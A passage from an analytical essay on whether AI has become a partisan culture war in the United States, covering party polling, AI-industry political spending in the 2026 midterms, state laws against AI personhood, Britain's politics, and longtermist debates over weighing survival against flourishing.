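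Trust has changed the most. The table shows Pew's results by party, counting independents who lean towards a party as its supporters. The 2026 figures on government and companies come from a February survey of 5,119 adults, reported in Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

| Opinion | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 | 59% | 46% |
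| | 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

Whether the gap between the parties has widened since 2023 therefore depends on the survey question. The gap closed on general concern, at least until 2025. It reversed on confidence in the government, and a new one opened on confidence in companies. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in another survey, the Axios Harris Poll 100, the parties had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024 but were far apart by 2026. But the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

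### The influence of party leaders

These AI polls can't show how much party leaders have influenced opinion, because none of them included an experiment on party cues. In a good experiment, researchers would tell a random half of the sample where each party's leaders stand on an AI law, tell the other half nothing, and compare their answers. Merkley and Stecula did something similar on climate change.

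Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president during Pew's 2024 survey, and Trump was president during the 2026 one. Between the two surveys, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in federal regulation of AI rose by 20 points, while the share of Republicans fell by 9 points. People had good reason to change their answers even if their views of AI stayed the same, because a different government was now doing the regulating.

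People divide much more when the question names a politician. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes a survey in which 73% of Democrats but 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would do better on AI regulation. That 65-point gap is close to the gaps of 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Such a question mostly measures how people feel about Harris, but the answers also suggest how opinion might look if voters came to associate AI rules with one party's candidate.

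AI hadn't fully become a partisan issue by 2026. In an NBC News poll from March, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), 20% of voters thought Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% thought Democrats were. A third said neither party was good at it. The Republican pollster Bill McInturff called the issue "up for grabs". In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats, but in an AP-NORC poll a few weeks later, few people thought either party had an advantage. Trump had by then publicly opposed slowing AI development, but about half of Republicans still thought it was moving too fast.

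### The statement against superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Prince Harry. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, did not sign this one.

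The statement lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedom to extinction, so its signatories could support it for very different reasons. A union member might want to protect jobs, and a Catholic might want to protect human dignity. The statement is also about the long-run future, because it would give the public a say in whether anyone builds machines that surpass people. But like the 2023 statement, it leaves open what should happen afterwards.

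The institute also commissioned the research firm Bryson Gillette to poll 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to the institute, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for a ban, but its result fits the other polls. These figures do not show how far the parties differ.

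Pollsters have asked much less about AI rights. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to non-human minds, 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69% supported a ban on creating it. Supporters of legal rights are numerous enough to form one side of a serious dispute, but the support for a ban suggests that many people would prefer to avoid the dispute by never building such machines. The survey came before AI was a major campaign issue, and people who would protect a hypothetical sentient machine may feel differently about the chatbots they use.

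### Republicans and Democrats who take up AI risk

Politicians from both parties have opposed the AI industry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. That September Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require companies to submit their most advanced systems to a federal programme for testing before release. The Republican congresswoman Celeste Maloy has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. In his victory speech in November 2026, the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own product could cause human extinction.

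Most of these politicians talk about jobs, children, security or the power of companies. Some conservatives also object to the future they think the industry wants. Hawley told the National Conservatism conference in 2025 that American ideals could not coexist with a transhumanist revolution. Bannon's programme *War Room* has an editor for transhumanism, Joe Allen, who published a book about it in 2023. These objections are the clearest sign that a contested vision of the future has influenced American politics. But they divide the right, because the people Hawley and Bannon attack include some of Trump's donors and allies in the technology industry.

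In her interview with Qureshi, Jasmine Sun describes a wider coalition against AI, made up of unions that fear for jobs, social conservatives alarmed by AI companions, environmentalists who oppose data centres, and defenders of the states' right to make their own laws. These groups have little else in common, and they can oppose AI without having an opinion about posthuman life.

### The White House and its critics

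The White House has tried to give safety advocates a political label. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people into supporting rules that would hurt smaller competitors. In February 2026, during a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its systems, Trump called it a radical left company. Sun reports that "doomer", a word for people who expect AI to cause disaster, has become "an extremely effective insult" in Washington.

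These attacks can lead Republicans to see caution about AI as left-wing. They arose from disputes over regulation, competition and who controls weapons. Anthropic could have faced the same attack over its support for state laws even if it had published nothing about the far future.

In mid-September 2026, days after Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he nevertheless signed a voluntary accord with OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord had no legal force. Trump told reporters that the companies would "self-police", according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. In the newspaper's poll, which began the following week, most Georgia Republicans preferred more government regulation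 to companies regulating themselves.

The accord shows that Trump could make a deal with a company he had attacked, which would be harder in a full culture war. He still opposed slowing AI development because he feared that China would get ahead. His supporters heard that AI needed some precautions, but also that people who wanted stronger ones were on the other side.

### Rival political committees

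The most expensive dispute of the 2026 elections was mainly about whether Congress should pass national AI rules that override state laws. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* calls this a key disagreement between the committees that spent money on AI.

Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, began in August 2025 with money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It has separate arms to support Democrats and Republicans. Its rival Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, wants stricter rules. Public First's leaders are two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson. Carson had told Faggella's symposium that AI should remain a tool. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's spending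 at more than $63 million and Leading the Future's at at least $54 million.

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had written an AI safety law for New York. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher. Because both were Democrats, voters could hardly use party loyalty to choose between them, and the seat was likely to go to a Democrat whichever of them won the primary.

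After that, both networks largely stayed out of close races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general elections. The Intercept's article, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), attributes the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and the investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said he would not give again.

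The committees' win rates are weak evidence of public opinion. Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported and 10 of the 17 whom Public First supported, but many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. Some of its winners also disagree with its donors. Ben McAdams, a Democrat from Utah, called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, endorsed state regulation after the group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him.

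### What the November elections showed

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026, and anger over data centres contributed to some of their victories, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio campaigned on the subject and defeated Republican incumbents. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite $4.8 million of support from committees linked to the AI industry. This was those committees' biggest bet of the general election, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

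AI probably did not decide the national result. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) uses the AP Voter Poll to describe an electorate mostly exhausted and exasperated by Trump, so Democrats might have won many of the same seats whatever they said about data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one.

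Large majorities, including most Republicans, did not want a data centre in their community, though those Republicans still usually voted for their own party. When the October poll asked Georgians about building more data centres for AI in their state, 79% of Democrats but only 47% of Republicans were opposed. Some people may support building data centres in their state but not near their own homes.

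The winners may turn these local complaints into a party position. Greg Casar, who leads the progressive Democrats in the House, said the new majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026). A Republican lobbyist told the same reporters that the slogan "beat China" had not persuaded voters where her party needed it to. Republican politicians may move closer to the Democrats on AI if they agree with her, but if they defend the industry because Democrats are attacking it, the parties will move further apart.

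Candidates fought almost entirely over immediate concerns. Residents worried about electricity, water and noise, workers about their jobs, and campaigners about billionaires buying elections. Ossoff's remark on extinction was an exception, though he used it to attack rich men for endangering everyone else.

### Laws against AI personhood

Some states have already legislated on one question about the long-run future, whether AI can be a legal person. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Idaho's legislature declared that AI could not have legal personhood. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Republicans controlled all three legislatures. In 2025 Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican state representative in Ohio, introduced a bill that would declare AI systems non-sentient and prevent them from marrying, owning property or running a company.

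A legal person can own things, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies have this status although nobody thinks they have feelings, so a law that denies it to AI does not settle whether a machine can suffer. One practical aim of such a law is to keep people responsible. If a company could blame an accident on an AI system with no money of its own, the victims might get nothing. Someone who wants conscious machines treated more kindly could accept the law for that reason.

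The laws still favor one side of the dispute over machine minds. They apply however intelligent or sensitive a future system turns out to be, and Ohio's bill would declare by statute that such systems are not sentient, though that is a question for science and philosophy. A legislature could repeal these laws later, but anyone who wanted to give machines the vote or let them inherit the Earth would first have to get the laws overturned.

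These bills are weaker evidence of a culture war than they may seem. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah list AI with animals and parts of nature, and the Utah bill was largely a response to campaigners who wanted legal rights for the Great Salt Lake. AI was added to an older dispute about the environment. Only the Ohio bill is about AI alone. Small groups have begun to campaign for AI rights, but the Democratic Party has not taken up their cause, so only one side of the issue is organised and it faces hardly any opposition.

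The dates also weaken the case for silence, because researchers who avoided the subject did not keep it out of politics. Idaho's legislators rejected legal rights for AI when few voters had used a chatbot, and they did not need discussions of machine successors on a rationalist forum to prompt them.

### Britain

People in many countries are concerned about AI, but concern is unusually high in the United States. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found in *Concern and excitement about AI* that a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries were more concerned than excited in 2025, compared with about half in the United States. Britain is a useful comparison because it also has competing parties and a large AI industry.

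The Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023 and founded a government institute to test advanced systems. Labour kept the institute when it took power the next year, but replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". Labour had also promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but delayed them. In December 2025, more than 100 members of the Commons and Lords from several parties supported a campaign for such rules. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the group behind the campaign, 60% of Britons favoured a ban on AI smarter than humans.

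Parliament's fiercest AI dispute of 2025 was over copyright. The House of Lords repeatedly voted to make AI companies disclose which works they had used, and the government resisted. Musicians and film-makers wanted payment for their work, so this too was a conflict over money and corporate power. British politicians have openly discussed superintelligence and extinction without dividing along party lines, which suggests that public discussion of extreme risks doesn't divide parties by itself. This is weaker evidence about posthuman ideals, which few British politicians have raised. Party divisions may still emerge if a party leader attacks the safety institute or a technology billionaire pays for a campaign.

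### Whether AI has become a culture war

In a culture war, people's opinions on an issue show which group they belong to. One way to test for this is to measure how well an opinion about AI predicts someone's party. In a group that is half Democrats and half Republicans, a random guess at a member's party would be right half the time. The table shows how likely a member of that group is to be a Democrat given their opinion about AI, based on the polls above.

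| Her opinion | Democrats who agree | Republicans who agree | Chance that she is a Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | 82% | 61% | 57% |
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 60% |
| No more AI data centres (Georgia) | 79% | 47% | 63% |
| Harris would do better on AI regulation | 73% | 8% | 90% |

People's views on AI predict their party poorly, while their views of a politician predict it very well. Opposition to data centres is the AI view most closely tied to party, but almost half of Georgia's Republicans share it.

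Compromise is also still possible. After the elections, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate and called for a broad coalition. That position suits a group that wants to block strict rules, but senators can work together on stricter ones too, as Hawley and Blumenthal did with their bill. The conflict has been a major election issue for only about a year, which is too short to call it lasting.

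Warning signs of a culture war include two attacks that Sun mentions, a petrol bomb thrown at Sam Altman's house and shots fired at the home of a politician who had supported a data centre. Trump, by attacking Anthropic, and the Democrats, by campaigning against AI billionaires, also encourage voters to see AI as a fight between their own side and an enemy. But the hostility is mostly between the public and the industry, and both parties' voters are on the public's side. Voters have begun to divide by party on trust and on data centres, but at the end of 2026 the United States did not have a culture war over AI.

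Visions of the long-run future caused only a small part of the existing conflict. They helped to turn Bannon and Hawley against the industry, and they led to the Ohio bill and the handover quarrel of November 2026. The parties did not take opposite sides on a posthuman future in any of these cases. Sun's interviews suggest why a politician would hesitate to defend such a future. She thinks that Silicon Valley's idea of utopia, in which people live for ever and no longer need to work, appeals to few other Americans. Campaigners who made these hopes a public issue would be more likely to unite both parties' voters against the AI industry than to divide them.

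## Weighing long-run questions against urgent risks

Even if arguing about the long-run future never starts a culture war, it takes time that people could spend preventing disasters. Many people in the safety communities think that is reason enough to leave the subject alone for now. William MacAskill thinks the future's quality deserves about as much effort as humanity's survival, and he supports this with a calculation.

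### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, distinguishes two ways to improve the long-run future. People can make humanity more likely to survive this century, which he calls Surviving, or make the future better if humanity does survive, which he calls Flourishing. A permanent loss of control to AI counts as a failure to survive, even if some people live through it. He measures flourishing as a percentage of the value of the best future that people could feasibly bring about.

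Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and survivors will reach 10% of the best feasible value. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 80% of 10%, or 8%. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the survivors' future perfect, while leaving the chance of survival at 80%, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. By this measure, falling short of the best future is a problem 36 times as large as failing to survive. Raising the value that survivors reach from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

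The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 36 is easy to misread. The two gains add up to 74 of the 92 points by which the future falls short of the ideal, and the other 18 come only from solving both problems. Survival also matters more when the future it leads to is better. If survivors could already expect a perfect future, removing the remaining threats to survival would be worth 20 points instead of 2.

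Nobody can solve either problem completely, so comparing small improvements is a better guide to what to do. According to Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to MacAskill's essay, a one-percentage-point increase in flourishing is worth as much as an eight-point increase in survival on the same figures. Other starting estimates give very different answers, as the table shows.

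| Chance of survival | Value that survivors reach | Size of the flourishing problem compared with the survival problem |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 10% | equal |

The last row applies the same formula to a much more pessimistic forecast. In the written discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the risk that misaligned superintelligence would wipe out the biosphere this century at about 90%, unless governments enforce a worldwide moratorium. Most published estimates are far lower. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites extinction risk estimates of 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, as well as Toby Ord's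 estimate of 16% for all existential risks this century.

The estimate for flourishing depends much more on a person's values. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people who have ended war and environmental destruction. Most people would probably consider this close to ideal, but someone who gives every additional happy life equal weight would consider it a tiny fraction of what is possible, because civilisation could spread to about 10²² stars. MacAskill himself finds this view hard to accept because it implies that people should give up a certain utopia for a minuscule chance of a larger one, even if losing the gamble meant extinction. The 10% figure therefore depends on a contested view of what a good future is, and a reader content with the common-sense utopia might replace it with 90%.

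### What debate would have to achieve

The same calculation can illustrate the choice about public debate, although nobody has measured how debate affects the chance of survival or the value that survivors reach. Suppose that open debate helps people choose better and raises that value from 10% to 11%, but also starts a quarrel that makes safety laws harder to pass. The chance of survival could fall by around 7 percentage points, from 80% to about 73%, before the harm outweighed the gain. If debate instead raised the value from 90% to 91%, survival could fall by less than 1 point, because one extra point is a much smaller proportional improvement when the future is already good.

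Debate could also make the future worse. If an angry campaign persuaded people to rule out good options, and the value that survivors reach fell from 10% to 9%, the loss would be as bad as an 8-point fall in the chance of survival. Someone who thinks a one-point gain and a one-point loss are equally likely shouldn't expect debate to help. MacAskill's figures therefore give people a strong reason to care how a debate goes, but not necessarily to start one. He also doesn't want anyone to campaign for a particular utopia, and writes that committing to one vision today would be "a great mistake".

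This calculation gives almost no weight to people alive today. If failing to survive meant that everyone died, a 7-point fall in the chance of survival would equal nearly 600 million expected deaths among the world's 8 billion people. Few parents would accept that risk to their children in exchange for a slightly better civilisation in a million years. MacAskill agrees that people have special obligations to those alive now, and says these generally favour work on survival. He also thinks the human species would probably survive an AI takeover, though others on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed.

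The calculation also assumes that the future will be good overall. One forum user, Charlie Harrison, feared the future could be very bad if people treated digital minds as they now treat farm animals. Anyone who expects the future to hold more suffering than happiness should want to improve it before making it more likely to happen.

Even people who agree on the values may doubt that anyone can improve the far future. Forethought considers this the weakest part of its case. It guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected in money and labour received, so the two factors roughly cancel out. A proposal on AI rights or the ownership of distant stars usually needs new laws and perhaps a treaty, whereas a single foundation can pay for alignment research or stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic.

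Forethought expects far more money to go toward human survival as people recognise the danger. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies. Toby Tremlett doubted this extrapolation, because officials use the figure for much smaller decisions and would spend far more to free a few hostages. Forethought's broader point is still plausible, since most people would pay something to avoid dying but few would pay anything to have the galaxy divided wisely.

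### When waiting is safe

People who want to put off these questions assume that the choice will stay open and that people will decide better later. The second assumption is reasonable, and more secure than the first. Scientists may learn more about machine consciousness, and trustworthy AI systems could help people think through the arguments.

MacAskill and Moorhouse warned that some problems will arrive before a trustworthy superintelligence can help, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that some solutions also have to come early. For example, two companies can both gain by promising to share power while neither knows which of them will build the strongest AI, but once one has won, it has little reason to make that promise.

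*Beyond Existential Risk* describes two ways a choice could be lost for good. In the first, a ruler has an AI system enforce a constitution. The system can copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals haven't changed. In the second, groups settle other star systems. These may be much easier to defend than to attack, so the first settlers could keep them permanently. Even a dictator who secures power for only 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, and then use advanced AI to stay in power indefinitely.

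In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill lists several mechanisms that could lock in the long-run future, including the first immortal beings, but says he is not very confident that they will occur. During the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen told him that extinction is permanent, whereas changes to values and institutions tend to fade. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, but Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely.

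Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* notes that dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died naturally, so immortality could remove one of the main limits on tyranny. But it also notes that new technology has repeatedly overturned the balance of power, and advanced AI would bring a great deal of new technology. A reader suggested that the first missions to other galaxies could lock in the values of whatever civilisation grew there. Hutchinson replied that later, faster probes might overtake them.

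People who fear lock-in can sometimes work to prevent it without debating the ideal future. Besides the temporary commitments that Forethought recommends, they could campaign for a time-limited ban on claims to resources in space.

A safety measure can also settle part of the long-run future. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world where small terrorist groups could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable. Someone who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophe would create that government, even though the expected value of the future would fall from 99% to 95% of what a free and surviving civilisation would be worth. The example leaves out the 80 million expected deaths that a 1% risk implies among people alive today, many of whom might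 accept the government for that reason. But to choose sensibly, they would need to discuss what life under it would be like.

Nobody will deliberate about anything if the transition to advanced AI kills everyone. Matt Boyd, another forum user, called survival a "necessary precondition". He is right, but in MacAskill's calculation, a future in which people survive but achieve nothing of value is also worthless. A better reason to put survival first is that extinction is permanent, while survivors can often correct their mistakes, for example by repealing a bad law on AI rights. This reason is strong for most questions about posthuman life but weak for decisions people will make during the transition, such as who controls the first superhuman systems.

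A short deadline doesn't clearly favour either side. If advanced AI is close, people have less time to make some choices, but a new field of research also has less time to produce anything useful. Forethought expects new work on flourishing to do comparatively better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away.

### Whether attention is scarce

AI ethics researchers have complained that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased software, and a 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made the same complaint. If that is right, talk of uploaded minds could also distract people from the risk of extinction.

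Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first of these claims in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They showed one group five news headlines, with opening sentences, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw headlines about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

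The headlines about existential risk strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they slightly increased the belief that AI could cause such harms. In the second, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Every group in that experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

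This is good evidence against a large distraction effect, at least from reading a few headlines once. It can't rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, treats the result as an example of a general rule that goes well beyond what the experiments tested.

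Hoes and Gilardi used headlines about catastrophe, none of which discussed whether machines should succeed humanity. To test the fear behind the safety communities' silence, researchers could show some participants an argument about machine successors or AI rights, then ask all participants whether they support a law on testing dangerous AI systems. If support were lower among those who had read the argument, especially in one party, that would be some experimental evidence for the fear.

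A person can worry about their job and about human extinction at the same time, but a researcher who spends an afternoon testing an AI system can't also spend it writing about voting rights for digital minds. A Senate committee can hold only so many hearings, and a senator who uses up favours on a bill about AI personhood may have none left for one about safety tests. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people worry about, so their results are little evidence of how researchers or legislators divide their time.

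Concern also doesn't reliably lead to action. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, people respond weakly to messages about extinction partly because they are reluctant to think about death and struggle to connect the danger to their own lives. Campaigners would probably find it even harder to connect the settlement of distant galaxies to people's lives.

Researchers can't always switch between long-run questions and urgent risks. Rafael Ruiz, commenting on Hutchinson's post, pointed out that longtermists are largely philosophers, with no particular expertise in making AI systems safe. A philosopher who studies the rights of digital minds may take nothing away from the work of testing those systems. Donations and capable generalists are easier to move. MacAskill estimates that the effective altruism and AI safety communities devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour to AI safety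 as to preventing a few people from using AI to seize extreme power. If this rough estimate is right, moving 1% of the resources for AI safety would increase the smaller effort by 10% to 100%.

### What longtermists chose

During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025, users voted on whether an extra worker or donor would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) defined "our" as all intelligent life that began on Earth, so an outcome in which AI killed every human might still count as survival.

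William Kiely thought this definition completely changed the meaning of the question, and ignored it when he voted. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted it, and so counted most of the danger from AI as a threat to the quality of the future, "even if all the humans die". Tremlett considered counting machine survivors only if they were conscious or morally valuable. Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagreed about moral value would also disagree about what counts as extinction. The participants had set out to compare two priorities but ended up discussing whether machines could be acceptable successors to humanity. People who avoid that question may still have to answer it when they define the disaster they want to prevent.

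Many voters preferred work on extinction for practical reasons. A user called Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important but "much less tractable". Tremlett was also uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond making sure that it exists, because visions he would have found acceptable a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. In the symposium, Tyler John, who advises philanthropists, described attempts to change the future's direction as long-term "power grabs" by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified. If longtermists themselves see such work this way, outsiders are unlikely to trust it more.

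By May 2026 Hutchinson thought that longtermists had shifted their focus from extinction to dangers such as extreme concentration of power. One reason she gave was that AI systems understood human wishes better than many people had expected, which made a takeover by a machine with alien goals seem less likely. She also thought that progress, though fast, had been gradual enough for ambitious people to see what was coming and plan to control it, and that American government had become worse at restraining them. She worried that some longtermists had changed their priorities for the weaker reason that more people find concentrated power a plausible danger, so it attracts more allies than extinction does.

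MacAskill supported her impression with a survey he had run at a conference that February, though only 16 people answered. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first among nine priorities and the risk from misaligned AI second. AI wellbeing and rights came seventh, and space governance came last. If these answers are at all typical, longtermists have become more interested in what happens after humanity survives, but not in the questions most likely to divide the public.

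### Studying the questions without campaigning

Some people could study the long-run future while the rest of the safety communities continue to work on urgent risks, without anyone starting a public campaign about the long-run future. Forethought recommends something close to this. It considers research and new organisations the most important work at present, because nobody yet knows which policies would help, and it advises many people to stay in established fields where they would do more good. MacAskill likewise describes his proposals in *How to Make the Future Better* as only potential actions at this stage.

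MacAskill has seen this approach work before. In 2012 and 2013 he attended seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and he told 80,000 Hours that he was later struck by how much early research on misaligned AI had achieved. When people began to build the systems Bostrom had worried about, a small field already existed and could train newcomers. The example is encouraging, but MacAskill chose it because it succeeded. Other speculative fields may have produced nothing useful and been forgotten.

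Forethought suggests that researchers start with small, present-day versions of long-run questions. Governments will soon have to decide who may own the minerals in an asteroid, and the rule they choose could influence how later governments divide other star systems. Companies already choose which values to give their AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends early work on designing institutions for the rights of digital beings, so that officials don't have to learn the subject during a crisis.

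Keeping research separate from campaigning would protect the safety communities from some of the harm that debate can cause. An organisation that lobbies for accident reporting could truthfully say that it takes no position on machine successors, and refer journalists to scholars who publish on the subject under their own names. But the scholars would have to publish openly, since private research on humanity's future would confirm what critics such as Gleiberman already suspect. They would also need to include people who reject transhumanism. Otherwise a small group with similar values would define the options before anyone else saw them, which is what Cremer and Kemp objected to.

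Research alone won't change a law. If a legislature is about to decide whether AI systems can ever have legal rights, scholars who say nothing leave the decision to those who do take part, as with the bill in Ohio. Scholars could testify about what scientists know and recommend a date for reviewing the law, without campaigning for either side. That would be harder if the research clearly supported a conclusion the public disliked. Forethought expects that people may deny AI systems any welfare rights out of self-interest, even if granting them would be right. Anyone convinced that millions of machines were suffering would find it hard to stick to research, just as people who fear extinction do more than write papers about it.
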